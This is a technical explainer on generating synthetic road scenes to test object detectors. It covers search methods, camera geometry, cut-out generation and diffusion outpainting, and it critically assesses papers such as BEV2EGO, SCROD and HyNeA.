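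To compare the methods fairly, the researchers first tested all 1,032 combinations, which took about 200 hours on one graphics card, or 12 minutes per combination. Bayesian optimization found all of the worst 10% after testing about 300 combinations according to one passage of the paper, or about 40% of the total (413) according to another. Those tests would take 60 to 83 hours. Testing in random order would require 1,023 combinations on average to find them all. The genetic algorithm came second, and combinatorial testing did little better than random selection.

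This result is weaker evidence against combinatorial testing than it appears. A covering array spreads its tests evenly, so there is no reason to expect an unusually large share of them to fail. Its advantage is that it tests every small combination of values, which this comparison did not measure. The set that Le Coz and colleagues describe as 3-wise also cannot provide full 3-way coverage, because it has only 61 combinations, while colour, location and weather alone have about 200 valid ones.

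The search was efficient because the classifier's accuracy followed a simple pattern. The prediction model, Lasso, adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each attribute value, so "night" lowers the predicted accuracy equally for every dog. This works well if combining difficult values reduces accuracy in a regular way. It cannot predict a failure that appears only when several individually harmless values occur together, as with the orange minivan. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that a search can miss a combination that is difficult for a different reason from the rest, and that an incomplete search is not guaranteed to find every weak spot.

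Adaptive search is also more vulnerable than random sampling to faults in the generator. For a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night, nearly all the images looked like cartoons, even though they had passed the filter. If the classifier does badly on such images, the search will choose more combinations like them. Its results can then contain a larger share of faulty scenes than a random sample, which includes them only as often as they occur in the grid.

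### Searching with the detector's gradients

The dog experiment used only the classifier's outputs. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) also use the internal calculations of the model they are testing. Their method, HyNeA, searches for small changes to a single image. They tested it on the detector YOLOv8 with generated road scenes.

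The program starts with a scene in which YOLOv8 detects a chosen class of object. It attaches a trainable network to the diffusion model, which at first has no effect on the picture. It then calculates a loss with two parts:

loss = pixel difference from the starting image + mismatch between the leading detections and a chosen wrong result

The leading detections are the five with the highest confidence. The program works backwards from the loss through the detector and every denoising step to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight of the added network would alter the loss. It adjusts the weights, redraws the scene and repeats these steps until the detector fails.

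Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with GIFTbench, which mixes and mutates the generator's starting noise and needs no access to the detector's internals. Each method produced 50 road scenes, ten for each of five classes.

| Average result on road scenes | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Leading detections that changed class | 100% | 72% |
| Detector evaluations per case | 6 | 232 |
| Time per case | 113 seconds | 175 seconds |
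| Trillions of arithmetic operations per case | 729 | 13,486 |

HyNeA used about 40 times fewer detector evaluations than GIFTbench but took only about a third less time. Each HyNeA evaluation took roughly 20 seconds, compared with less than one second for GIFTbench, because tracing gradients through the whole diffusion process is slow. The times varied widely from case to case, with standard deviations nearly as large as the averages.

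Despite the 100% success rate, some of the 50 scenes may not have exposed a real error, because HyNeA identifies failures by comparing the detector's new output with its output on the starting image. If the changes make a car unrecognisable, the detector may be right not to report it, but HyNeA still counts a failure. In a separate experiment on ImageNet classes, human judges said that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original object, compared with 46% for GIFTbench. Nobody did the same check on the road scenes.

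HyNeA also tests for something different from BEV2EGO. It finds a failing image close to a given scene, but doesn't show that the error is systematic. To find out whether it is, a tester would have to describe the altered scene and generate it again with new seeds. HyNeA also requires access to the detector's weights, which a carmaker may not have if it buys the detector from a supplier.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

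The failure rate found by a search can overstate how common failures are. Suppose a detector fails on 50 of 1,000 combinations. A random test of 200 combinations would find about ten failures, a rate of 5%, while a good search of the same size might find 40, a rate of 20%. If the search continued through all 1,000, its rate would also fall to 5%. Le Coz and colleagues saw this effect in their experiment. The average accuracy over all tested combinations moved towards the overall figure as the search ran out of combinations with low accuracy. HyNeA's failure rate of 100% is an extreme case, since the program keeps changing each image until the detector fails.

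The random test gives a fair estimate of the share of combinations that fail, but that share is not the failure rate on real roads. BEV2EGO's grid contains as many purple cars as white ones. One background in six is a snowy street, while the real traffic situations that Ramdhan and colleagues counted included no snowy roads. The 50 failing combinations in the example could account for 0.1% of cars on the road or 10%, and the synthetic test would give the same 5% failure rate in both cases.

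A tester could correct for this by multiplying the failure rate on each combination by how often it occurs in traffic. These frequencies are mostly unknown for rare combinations, and estimating them by multiplying the frequencies of the separate attributes would ignore correlations between the attributes.

It is easier to estimate how often the known failures occur as a group. After a search, the tester can count how many real images not used in the search contain any of the failing combinations. If none of 10,000 independent images contains one, the group probably makes up less than about 0.03% of driving. This limit applies only to the failures the search found, so a separate random sample is still useful for estimating how many others remain in the grid.

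## Turning a bird's-eye-view layout into cars in the camera image

A bird's-eye-view map gives a car's position and heading but not its appearance. A simulator would take the appearance from a 3D model, which it can draw from any viewpoint. BEV2EGO has no 3D models, so it generates a flat picture of each car at a suitable angle, cuts the car out, and calculates where in the camera image to paste it and at what size. It makes the cut-outs with a method from SCROD and places them using standard camera geometry.

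### From a photograph to a cut-out

SCROD starts with a real photograph of a car from the side, such as the black sports car in Boreiko and colleagues' example. All car types start from the same side view, so a 50° turn gives an SUV and a sports car the same orientation. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose tool for outlining objects in images, separates the car from its background.

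To recolour the car, the program first runs a Canny edge detector, which marks where brightness changes sharply and produces a line drawing with doors, windows and wheels but no colour. A diffusion model then fills in the drawing using a text prompt such as "new green sports car". ControlNet, an additional network, makes the model follow the line drawing as well as the prompt. Shifting the colours of the photograph directly would fail for this car because black paint has almost no hue. The same step could also make a clean car dirty or change its surface texture.

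SAM cuts the recoloured car out of its new background, and a model called Zero-1-to-3 redraws it from the requested angle. An upscaler makes the new image four times as wide and four times as tall. Ordinary image software then shrinks the car to the required size and moves it into position.

| Step | Tool | Time | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut out the car | SAM | 4 seconds | Missing mirrors or tyres, leftover scraps of road |
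| Recolour it | Canny edges and ControlNet | 20 seconds | Paint on windows or wheels, reflections redrawn as bodywork |
| Rotate it | Zero-1-to-3 | 2 seconds | Wrong angle or proportions, a badly guessed front, rear or far side |
| Enlarge it | Stable Diffusion x4 upscaler | 19 seconds | Invented fine detail, such as grilles and badges |
| Resize and place it | Ordinary image software | No model needed | A size that does not suit the position |

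The times are for one image at a time on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The list of errors is inferred from how each tool works. Boreiko and colleagues say only that the quality of the models SCROD uses limits its control over the image.

Errors in the early steps carry over into the later ones. If SAM cuts off the SUV's wing mirror, the mirror will also be missing from the line drawing and from every coloured or rotated version made from it. A tester who uses one photograph per car type could conclude that a detector does badly on SUVs in general, when the cause is one faulty outline. Repeating the test with new background seeds would not expose the mistake, but starting from a photograph of another SUV probably would.

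The four generated steps take 45 seconds, or 49 if the second use of SAM takes as long as the first. The order of the steps lets a tester reuse much of this work. Painting five car types in 11 colours gives 55 cars and takes about 18 minutes. Rotating each car to 19 angles and enlarging the results gives 1,045 cut-outs and takes about six hours. The tester can then paste these cut-outs at any size, in any position and on any background. Making 16 different drawings of every cut-out would take about four days.

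### Rotating a car from a single picture

Zero-1-to-3 is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Objaverse, a collection of 3D objects. Software can render each object from two viewpoints and record the exact rotation between them. The network learns to produce the second view from the first view and the rotation. It can then generate new views from a photograph of an object that has no 3D model. BEV2EGO uses a later version, Zero123-XL, trained on more than ten million objects.

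A photograph of a car from the side shows almost nothing of its front or rear, so the network infers their shape and appearance from other objects in its training data. A 10° turn keeps most of the photographed surface in view, while a 90° turn replaces nearly all of it with inferred surfaces.

One of SCROD's results suggests that the large turns may be unreliable. Boreiko and colleagues tested five detectors on a black sports car turned by −90° against a plain blue background, at several sizes. Each detector failed on 83% to 98% of the images. Their most common wrong labels included "airplane", "mouse", "kite" and "giraffe".

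Boreiko and colleagues argue that an error is unlikely to come from the generator if it occurs mainly in one detector. By the same reasoning, an error in all five detectors could well come from the generator. Someone would have to look at the images to tell whether it did, or whether the images were good and a small black car seen end-on against plain blue is hard for any detector.

Another SCROD result is much stronger evidence of a fault in the detector. Faster R-CNN failed on 100% of the images of sports cars, in every colour, when the cars were at −50°, on a grey background and reduced in size by a factor of six. Its most common wrong answer was "airplane". YOLOv5x6 made no errors on the same images. Zero-1-to-3 had also redrawn the car with 16 different seeds, so a flaw in a single drawing cannot explain the result. The images of the purple coupe all share one drawing of the car, so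 that explanation cannot be ruled out for them.

Zero-1-to-3 may also draw the car at a different angle from the one requested. It turns the car relative to the starting picture, so if that photograph was taken slightly from the front, every later view is off by the same amount. Boreiko and colleagues did not measure how accurate the angles in SCROD are. An error of a few degrees matters little for a broad finding such as "the detector is worse on rear views", but for a result as narrow as FCOS's failure on the purple coupe, it could mean that the failure occurs at a different angle on a real car.

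### Projecting the map into the camera

SCROD's tests contain only one car, so they cannot show what happens when one car hides part of another. BEV2EGO adds a second car and uses a pinhole camera model to determine how the cars overlap in the image. In a bachelor's thesis on bird's-eye views of intersections, Mulder describes the pinhole camera as the simplest model for projecting a 3D world onto a flat image. A straight ray from each visible point passes through one tiny hole, and the point appears in the image where its ray meets the sensor.

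Two matrices describe such a camera. The first, K, contains its internal settings:

K = [f 0 u₀; 0 f v₀; 0 0 1]

Semicolons separate the rows. The focal length f, in pixels, controls the magnification, and (u₀, v₀) is the point in the image straight ahead of the camera, normally the centre. The full projection matrix is

P = K(R | −RC)

where C is the camera's position in the scene and R is a rotation matrix for the direction it faces. The bar means that −RC is an extra column to the right of R. To project a point (X, Y, Z), the program multiplies P by the column (X, Y, Z, 1). The part in brackets subtracts the camera's position from the point and turns the result into the camera's own directions. K then converts it into three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third gives the pixel coordinates.

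In BEV2EGO, the X axis runs across the scene, Y points up and Z points forward from the camera. The origin is the centre of the crossroads. The ego camera is behind the origin on the line X = 0, at a fixed height above the road. For the view from above, BEV2EGO moves the camera to a point over the centre. Some newer generators learn the relation between map and image from data instead of calculating it.

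The following numbers are invented. Suppose the 100-unit-wide roads represent real roads 14 metres wide. A typical car is then about 32 units long, 13 wide and 11 high. The camera is 12 units above the ground and 200 units behind the centre, and looks straight ahead, so R has no effect. The image is 512 by 512 pixels, and f is 500 pixels.

A red car and a blue car both drive directly away from the camera. On the map, the red car is 20 units to the right of the centre line and 60 units nearer to the camera than the centre of the crossroads. The blue car is 35 units to the right and 20 units nearer. The point on the road under the middle of the blue car is therefore (35, 0, −20). Subtracting the camera's position (0, 12, −200) gives (35, −12, 180), and K turns this into

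(500 × 35 + 256 × 180, 500 × (−12) + 256 × 180, 180) = (63,580, 40,080, 180)

Dividing by 180 gives a horizontal coordinate of 353 and a vertical coordinate of 223, measured from the lower left corner. The blue car is therefore 97 pixels to the right of the image centre and 33 pixels below it. The same calculation puts the red car 71 pixels to the right and 43 below.

| | Red car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|
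| Distance in front of the camera | 140 units | 180 units |
| Position to the right of the image centre | 71 pixels | 97 pixels |
| Base below the image centre | 43 pixels | 33 pixels |
| Height in the image | 39 pixels | 31 pixels |

For points on a flat road, the calculation also works backwards. With a level camera, the horizon is at the centre of the image, and a point on the road 33.3 pixels below it must be 500 × 12 / 33.3 = 180 units away. Mulder explains that this kind of mapping between two flat surfaces is called a homography. The formula fails for anything above the road. The blue car's roof is only 2.8 pixels below the horizon, so the formula would put it more than 2,000 units away. BEV2EGO therefore has to paste in upright cars separately rather than produce the whole ego view by warping a picture of the map.

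### Size and occlusion

BEV2EGO calculates a car's height in the image as

h(ẑ) = h₀ × f / max(1, ẑ)

where h₀ is the car's original height and ẑ is its distance from the camera. A car twice as far away appears half as high. The term max(1, ẑ) prevents the height from becoming enormous when the distance is close to zero. In the invented scene, the rule gives 11 × 500 / 140 = 39 pixels for the red car and 11 × 500 / 180 = 31 for the blue one.

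This rule is exact for a flat, upright object in front of a level camera if ẑ is the distance along the direction the camera faces. Using the straight-line distance to the car instead would make cars smaller, by only 2% for the blue car but by about 14% for a car 100 units to the side and 170 units ahead.

The calculated height also has to suit the car's position on the road. *Single View Metrology in the Wild* (2020) relates the heights of objects and of the camera to the boxes around the objects in an image, and uses the relation to train a network that estimates the camera's height. For a level camera on flat ground, the relation simplifies to

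car's height in the image / distance from its base up to the horizon = real height of the car / height of the camera

The ratio is 39.3 / 42.9 = 0.92 for the red car and 30.6 / 33.3 = 0.92 for the blue car, or about 11 / 12 in both cases. A tester can therefore find cars of the wrong size without knowing how far away they are.

BEV2EGO deliberately varies this ratio by multiplying a car's normal height by 0.8 to 1.2. On the invented scale, that makes the car 1.2 to 1.8 metres high, roughly the range from a low sports car to a tall SUV. But the program draws the factor independently of the car type, so it can stretch a sports car to 1.2 times its normal height and shrink the SUV beside it to 0.8 times. A detector that fails on such a pair might not fail on cars of ordinary proportions.

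The position of the horizon in the background also affects how tall a car looks. If the background generator puts the horizon 17 pixels below the image centre, the blue car's base is only 16 pixels below the horizon, and the car looks slightly more than twice its proper height. Tilting the camera upwards by just 2° would shift the horizon by that much (f × tan 2°). *Single View Metrology in the Wild* includes the tilt in full, whereas an earlier method simplified the equation by assuming a small tilt.

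Size alone can change a detector's output. Boreiko and colleagues generated images of a purple SUV on a foggy beach. FCOS labelled the SUV a bus in all 16 images when they reduced the images by a factor of 4.5, but recognised the car in 13 of 16 when they reduced them by a factor of 2. An error in the size rule could therefore create a failure at a position where a real car would cause none, or hide a failure that a real car would cause.

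A program can make the nearer red car cover the farther blue one by pasting the blue car first. If both cut-outs showed only the rear of the car, the blue car would extend from 79 to 115 pixels to the right of the image centre and the red car from 48 to 95. The red car would hide the left 43% of the blue car's width.

The camera also sees part of each car's left side, since both cars are to its right. When the corners of boxes 32 units long and 13 wide are projected into the image, the blue car spans pixels 73 to 127 and the red car spans pixels 43 to 107. The red car now hides 63% of the blue car's width. The overlap therefore depends on the angle each car is seen from as well as its position.

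Moving the blue car to the other side of the red one, from 35 units right of the centre line to 5, leaves their spacing on the map unchanged. The blue car is still 15 units to the side of the red car and 40 units farther away. However, its box now runs from 5 pixels left of the image centre to 35 pixels right of it, and the red car no longer hides any of it, so only the first scene tests the detector on a partly hidden car. A tester studying occlusion should therefore record the hidden share of each car in the image as well as the distance between the cars.

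The published spacing rules may also allow impossible scenes, since the centres of two cars can be as little as 21 units apart. At that distance, two cars that are each 32 units long would overlap if both pointed along the line between them. Unless the program rejects such cases, the result would look like one car very close in front of another.

### Why the viewing angle depends on position

A car straight ahead of the camera and driving away shows only its rear. If the car is in a lane further to the right, with the same heading on the map, its left side is also visible because the camera views it from a different angle. A cut-out that showed only the rear would make the car look as if it had turned slightly to the right.

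The size of the change depends on the car's bearing, which is the angle between straight ahead and the line from the camera to the car. The blue car's bearing is arctan(35 / 180) = 11°, and the red car's is arctan(20 / 140) = 8°. A car 100 units to the right of the same camera and 170 units ahead of it has a bearing of 30°.

BEV2EGO corrects for this effect, but the paper's text wrongly defines the corrected angle as the angle between a circle's tangent and its radius. That angle is always 90°, whatever the car's heading or position. An illustration in the paper shows a correction that makes sense, in which a heading of 45° becomes a viewing angle of 90°.

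The following formula is a reconstruction from that illustration and the geometry:

viewing angle = heading + arctan(x / ẑ)

Here x is the car's distance to the right of the camera, with negative values for cars on the left, and ẑ is its distance in front of the camera. A heading of 0° means the car is sideways across the view, as in SCROD's starting photograph, and 90° means it points directly away. Headings increase anticlockwise when viewed from above.

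The illustration fits this formula if the car is at a bearing of 45°. The car is then diagonally to the right of the camera and also points diagonally to the right, along the line of sight, so the camera sees it end-on. This example alone cannot prove the formula, because doubling the heading would also turn 45° into 90°. But doubling would ignore the car's position, which the correction is meant to account for.

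The illustration may also explain the mistake in the text. On a circle centered on the camera and passing through the car, the line of sight is a radius, and a car along the tangent shows its side. The correct viewing angle is therefore the angle between the tangent and the car's long axis. In the illustration, the long axis lies along the radius, so the text's description is right for this car but wrong for most others.

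With the reconstructed formula, the blue car's viewing angle is 90° + 11° = 101° and the red car's is 98°. BEV2EGO therefore needs slightly different pictures of the two cars, even though they face the same direction. A program that subtracted the bearing by mistake would draw the blue car at 79°, 22° from the correct angle, and show its right side instead of its left. This mistake would be easy to see for cars far to the side but hard to see for cars near the centre.

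The correction makes cut-outs harder to reuse, because a car's viewing angle now changes with its position on the map. At SCROD's speeds, rotating and enlarging one new picture for each of the 2,400 cars in BEV2EGO's main test would take 14 hours. Rounding every viewing angle to the nearest 10° would let a tester reuse a fixed set of cut-outs, with errors of up to 5°. Even an error that small could change the result for a detector as sensitive to angle as FCOS was with the purple coupe.

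The viewing angle also affects how testers should describe a failure. If a detector fails on cars with a heading of 90° only when they are far to the right, the cause could be their position in the image or the view of their left side. To find out which, a tester can move the car back to the centre and turn it until the same side appears at the same angle. If the detector still fails, the view is the more likely cause.

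### Limits of flat cut-outs

Because BEV2EGO has no 3D models, each cut-out has a fixed perspective. When a car is driving away, its front is farther from the camera than its rear and looks smaller. The far end of the invented car appears 28% smaller than the near end at a distance of 100 units, and 15% smaller at 200 units. Shrinking a cut-out reduces both ends by the same proportion, so the same cut-out cannot be right at both distances. The distortion is probably slight for distant cars and more visible for near ones, especially when they point towards or away from the camera.

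A real camera looks down more steeply on a near car than on a distant one. BEV2EGO also approximates this vertical angle, using a formula based on distance and limiting the result to between 5° and 15°. In the invented scene, the exact angles down to the base of the cars are 4.9° for the red car and 3.8° for the blue one, so the lower limit is nearly right for both. At 15°, the picture would show much of the roof, even though the camera is only one unit above it.

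All the cars also stand on flat ground. If the road beyond the camera rose by 3%, the blue car would be 5.4 units higher and appear 15 pixels further up in the image, about half its own height. A hill can hide the lower part of a car or bring the roof of a hidden car into view above the one in front. BEV2EGO's crossroads cannot produce these scenes, so its results provide little evidence of how detectors handle them.

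The object stage does not ensure that the two cars are lit from the same direction. Each keeps the highlights and shading from its own recolouring and rotation, so one car might look lit from its left and the other from its right. The background generator can add shadows and reflections on the road, but it must leave the cars unchanged. If a detector fails on such a pair, the tester should repeat the scene with new drawings of both cars before attributing the failure to their colour or position.

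The published tests contain only cars. Boreiko and colleagues expect SCROD to work for other objects common in the training data of its image models. Trucks and buses seem the easiest to add, since they are rigid and fairly symmetrical. For pedestrians, the tester would want to control both rotation and whether the person is walking, crouching or pushing a bicycle. Zero-1-to-3 changes only the viewpoint, so each of these poses would need its own starting photograph.

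## Generating the background around fixed cars

After BEV2EGO pastes two cars into the ego view, the rest of the picture is blank. A diffusion model then has to draw the road, the surroundings and the cars' shadows without changing the cars. Ordinary diffusion models can extend a car beyond its outline, so that its ground-truth box no longer fits. They can also draw a scene around it where no car could be driving, such as open water or treetops.

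### Filling in everything except the cars

A mask tells the program which pixels to generate. Let M be 1 in the blank region and 0 on the cars. The simplest method takes an ordinary text-to-image model and restores the cars after every denoising step:

picture = M × generated picture + (1 − M) × cars with the same amount of noise

*Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues, 2024) explains that images with a background generated around a fixed part often look incongruous because the model does not take proper account of that part. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) adds that blending with a fixed mask at every step often leaves visible seams along the mask's edge. In a detector test, a seam around a car could make the car easier to find than a real one.

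Inpainting models receive the fixed part of the picture as an extra input. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid, with four numbers per cell. Its inpainting version takes nine numbers per cell: four for the noisy picture, four for the picture with the missing region blanked out, and one for the mask. Because the cars are part of the input at every step, the network can match the surroundings to them.

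The compression limits how precisely the model can follow an outline. Each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the blue car in the earlier projection example, which is 31 pixels high, fills only about four rows of cells. Compressing and decompressing the picture can also alter small details of the car, even in the area the mask marks to be kept. *Domain-RAG* (2025), a method for making detector training images, enlarges each picture before outpainting and shrinks it afterwards. Doing the same would probably help BEV2EGO with distant cars.

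An object can change from image to image even if its region starts from the same noise each time. *Couple to Control* (2026) uses the same starting noise for the object while varying the background, but it still has to adjust that noise until the finished image matches the object.

### Why cars grow

Boreiko and colleagues use "over-generation" to mean outpainting that extends an object beyond its outline. In their example, the cut-out shows a sedan turned by 90°, and the prompt describes a snowy street. The standard inpainting model for Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns the sedan into a larger object.

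Eshratifar and colleagues trace the problem to how inpainting models are trained. The models are trained on photographs with missing patches, many of them random in shape and position. The patches often cut through an object, in which case the correct fill continues the object. A complete car on a blank canvas gives the model much the same input as the visible part of a larger object.

The prompt may also contribute. *Improving Text-Instance Alignment Of Foreground Conditioned Out-Painting Via Customized Concept Embedding* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "car" stands for cars in general, while the cut-out shows one particular car. The layers that link words to parts of the picture can therefore respond to "car" in the background too, which either extends the object past its boundary or creates a second object of the same kind. SCROD and BEV2EGO both use prompts that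 name cars, such as "cars are driving in a forest", so they may encourage both faults.

Over-generation can lower a good detector's score. Suppose a cut-out fills a box of 100 by 50 pixels and the model enlarges the car to 150 by 70. A detector that draws a perfect box around the enlarged car has an IoU of 5,000 / 10,500 = 0.48 with the recorded box, so the car counts as missed even at the lenient threshold of 0.5. If the car grows only to 120 by 55 pixels, the IoU is 0.76, which passes at 0.5 but fails at the four strictest COCO thresholds. The detector may also correctly label the enlarged object as something else, such as a bus.

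### Adapting the model with LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a small trained correction to a model's weights. If W is a table of weights in the original model, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A. If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.6 million values, a LoRA of rank 32 has 81,920, or 5% as many. A small team can therefore adapt a large model with modest equipment and data.

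For SCROD, Boreiko and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA on 19,721 photographs from COCO and BDD100K. The model received the vehicles and other road users cut out of each photograph, along with an automatic caption, and learned to reproduce the whole photograph. Training ran for 15,000 steps of eight images, or about six passes through the data. Because the cut-outs followed the objects' true outlines, the area just outside them was normally road, sky or buildings. With the same seed and prompt as before, the adapted model kept the sedan at its original size.

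The training may have encouraged the model to add unwanted cars. The program randomly removed some objects from the input if the remaining ones covered at least 10% of the picture. This gave the model more varied combinations to learn from, but the removed objects stayed in the photograph it had to reproduce, so it was rewarded for drawing vehicles that weren't in the input. BEV2EGO's training follows the same procedure.

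SCROD's model was also not given the location of the road. If the prompt mentions a lake, the model can put water under the car and still produce an attractive image that matches the text. Boreiko and colleagues found images from this model in which cars appeared to drive on trees or the sea.

### Adding the road with ControlNet

ControlNet, which SCROD uses to make a recoloured car follow a line drawing, can also make a scene follow a map of the road. It leaves the original network unchanged and trains a copy of the network's first half, which receives the map as an extra input. The copy's results pass through small connecting layers to the second half of the original:

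layer output = original output + w × connecting layer(copy's output)

The connecting layers start with their weights at zero, so at first the image is exactly what the original model would have generated. The map gains influence during training only as it proves useful. The tester chooses w when generating the image. In Eshratifar and colleagues' system, objects can grow freely at w = 0, and the control prevents growth most strongly at w = 1. BEV2EGO sets w to 1.

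BEV2EGO's map is a road mask that shows where the crossroads appears in the ego view. To train the ControlNet, Boreiko and colleagues needed photographs with both the cars and the road outlined, and only about 5,400 images in BDD100K had both. They trained it to reproduce the full photograph from the cut-out cars, the road mask and an automatic caption.

The mask constrains only the road. The sides of the road point towards the correct horizon, but the model can still draw the horizon in the wrong place, which makes the cars look too tall or too short.

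### The four candidates

Boreiko and colleagues compared four ways of generating the background, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last one attaches the trained ControlNet to the inpainting model.

| Model | How it receives the cars | Road mask | Main faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Direct input | No | Enlarges cars; implausible scenes |
| LoRA | Direct input | No | Alters the cars most; implausible scenes |
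| ControlNet | Through the added network | Yes | Repaints cars, sometimes in another colour |
| ControlNet with inpainting | Both ways | Yes | No major fault reported |

The ControlNet candidate uses an ordinary text-to-image model, which has no direct input for a fixed picture. It has to redraw the cars from what the ControlNet passes on, which helps explain why their colours change. When the same ControlNet is attached to an inpainting model, that model receives the cars directly and the ControlNet supplies the road.

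Boreiko and colleagues retrained the LoRA on the same images as the ControlNet. This makes the comparison fairer, but the retrained LoRA had about a quarter as many training images as SCROD's original, so its poor results may understate what the original could do.

### How the benchmark scores them

The test used 120 scenes, each with two randomly placed cars. Each method generated nine images per scene, or 1,080 images, and the results were scored on four measures.

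SAM IoU measures how closely the car in the generated image matches its original outline. Given one point at the centre of the original cut-out, the segmentation tool SAM marks the object there. The score is the area shared by SAM's region and the original cut-out, divided by the total area the two cover. If a car grows by a quarter of its area and SAM follows the new outline exactly, the score is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

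TIFA checks the content by asking a second model, mPLUG-large, questions about the image and counting how often it gives the expected answer. For a red sedan and a blue SUV, the nine questions are:

- Is there a sedan? Is there an SUV?
- Is there an asphalt road? What type of path is this?
- Is the sedan red? What colour is it?
- Is the SUV blue? What colour is it?
- Are the two cars driving?

The other two measures compare how each car looks before and after outpainting. MS-SSIM, the multi-scale structural similarity index, compares patterns of light and dark at several levels of detail. The pixel distance combines the differences between individual pixel values.

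| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SAM IoU | Cars that grow or merge with other objects | Changes to partly hidden cars; small additions that alter the box |
| TIFA | A missing road, wrong car types or colours | Cars beside the road, wrong scale, extra cars |
| MS-SSIM | Redrawn doors, windows and other structure | Everything outside the car |
| Pixel distance | Shifts in colour and brightness | Everything outside the car |

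The combined model had the best SAM IoU and TIFA scores, and it preserved the inside of the cars about as well as plain inpainting. Plain inpainting often enlarged the cars. ControlNet alone followed the road but changed the cars' pixels, and LoRA changed them even more. Boreiko and colleagues chose the combined model because it was the only one that kept the cars intact and put them on a road.

Eshratifar and colleagues' experiments support that choice. They built a similar system on Stable Diffusion 2, using the object's outline as the control map, and measured growth as

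growth = area of (new outline ∪ old outline) − area of old outline

with areas as shares of the whole image. On five datasets, plain inpainting produced average growth of 0.06 to 0.12. Adding a ControlNet reduced this to between 0.01 and 0.04, a 3.6-fold improvement on average. Attaching a ControlNet to the text-to-image model instead left growth at 0.13, no better than plain inpainting. So the outline control worked well only in combination with an inpainting model, as in BEV2EGO.

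Their system had about 174,000 training images, some 32 times as many as BEV2EGO's, and its control map marked only the object. The size of the improvement may therefore not carry over to two cars and a road. With the stronger control, the images also matched their prompts slightly less well than those from plain inpainting.

### What the judges can get wrong

SAM and mPLUG-large are image models that can make mistakes, so a poor score may come from their errors rather than from the generated image. Given a single point in the middle of a car, SAM could mark only a door. Eshratifar and colleagues reduced this risk by giving SAM ten random points inside and outside the object, and by running it both before and after outpainting. Errors that SAM makes in both cases largely cancel out. BEV2EGO compares SAM's new region with the original outline, so any error by SAM lowers the score even if the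 car has not changed.

SAM IoU can also stay high when a car grows in a way that matters to a detector. Suppose a car covers 4,000 pixels inside a box of 100 by 50, and the model adds a tow bar 40 pixels long and 5 high. The outlines have an IoU of 0.95, but a box around the car and tow bar has an IoU of only 0.71 with the original box. Comparing the boxes around the two outlines would reveal the problem.

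The benchmark also calculates SAM IoU only for cars that are not partly hidden. But BEV2EGO has two cars mainly to test occlusion, and a partly hidden car seems the most likely to grow, because the model is given only part of it. The tests of occluded cars therefore use images in which the benchmark did not check those cars' outlines.

TIFA's questions also have weaknesses. The expected answer to six of the nine is "yes", so a judge that always answered "yes" would score at least 67%. If both cars are sedans, "What colour is the sedan?" has two correct answers. With five car types chosen at random, the two cars share a type in one scene in five. The only accepted answer to the question about the type of path is "asphalted road", although "snow" and "sand" are among the options. If the benchmark used the same backgrounds as the main test, a well-drawn snowy street could lose points on this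 question.

None of the questions are about whether the cars are on the road or how many cars there are. A picture with a road on the left and a car in a tree on the right could pass every question, unless the judge decided that the car was not driving.

A model scores best on MS-SSIM and pixel distance when it leaves the cars exactly as they were, which is not always realistic. A distant car should look paler in fog and darker at dusk. A model that made these changes would score worse than one that left a bright, sharp car in the fog. SCROD's images of the purple coupe on a foggy street may have this problem, and an unnaturally sharp car could be easier or harder for a detector to recognise.

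None of the scores measure shadows. Boreiko and colleagues argue that outpainting looks more natural than pasting a car into a finished background because the model adds shadows and reflections, but they support this only with example images. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, LayerDiffuse had the most accurate outlines but produced a drinks can that floated in the air, so a good outline score doesn't guarantee that a car will appear to stand on the road.

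People could check most of these points directly by rating one image per scene from each method. With 120 scenes and four methods, that would take 480 judgements. The questions could cover shadows, scale and extra vehicles, and the answers would also show how often SAM and mPLUG-large are wrong.

### Extra cars and other faults in practice

The AIDOVECL vehicle dataset gives an idea of how often such faults occur. For *AIDOVECL*, Kazemi, Fatima and colleagues (2026) cropped vehicles from more than 5,000 photographs, placed each one at a random size and position on a blank canvas, and outpainted the surroundings with the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting model that SCROD started from. They tried to avoid the model's faults in three ways, without retraining it.

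Each crop includes a little of the original background around the vehicle. This gives the model real road or sky to extend, which should make it less likely to extend the vehicle. The method works with photographs but not with BEV2EGO's cut-outs, which have no original background after recolouring and rotation.

Second, the prompts describe an empty scene, such as a street on a sunny day "with no vehicle", and a negative prompt lists cars, trucks, buses and other traffic. A negative prompt usually replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so it steers the picture away from whatever it lists. Kazemi and colleagues say this prevented unwanted vehicles in almost all cases. Their approach also fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation, since the model is less likely to draw another car when the prompt does not describe one. BEV2EGO could use the same approach, although without the word "car"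 the model might be less likely to put a road under the cut-out.

Third, a program rejects images that score badly on three measures of picture quality. Generating one image takes about five seconds, but getting an acceptable one takes 30 to 60 seconds on average, or roughly six to twelve attempts. At that rate, BEV2EGO's 10,800 images would take four to eight days instead of 15 hours.

About 5.5% of the images that passed filtering still had visible faults when people inspected them. These included extra vehicles without labels, distorted roads, patchy or abrupt boundaries, and snow in only part of the picture. The rate was probably higher before filtering, and it could be higher still for BEV2EGO, since AIDOVECL has only one vehicle per image. Kazemi and colleagues warn that with several objects, one can dominate while others become faint or disappear. One of the remedies they propose is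 a ControlNet that supplies the structure of the scene, which is close to what BEV2EGO does.

An extra car affects some scores more than others. BEV2EGO's failure score considers only boxes that overlap the intended car, so an extra car far down the road hardly matters. If the extra car is directly behind the intended one, the detector's box for it could overlap the intended car enough to hide a miss. In a test that counts false alarms, every correct detection of an extra car would be counted as a false alarm.

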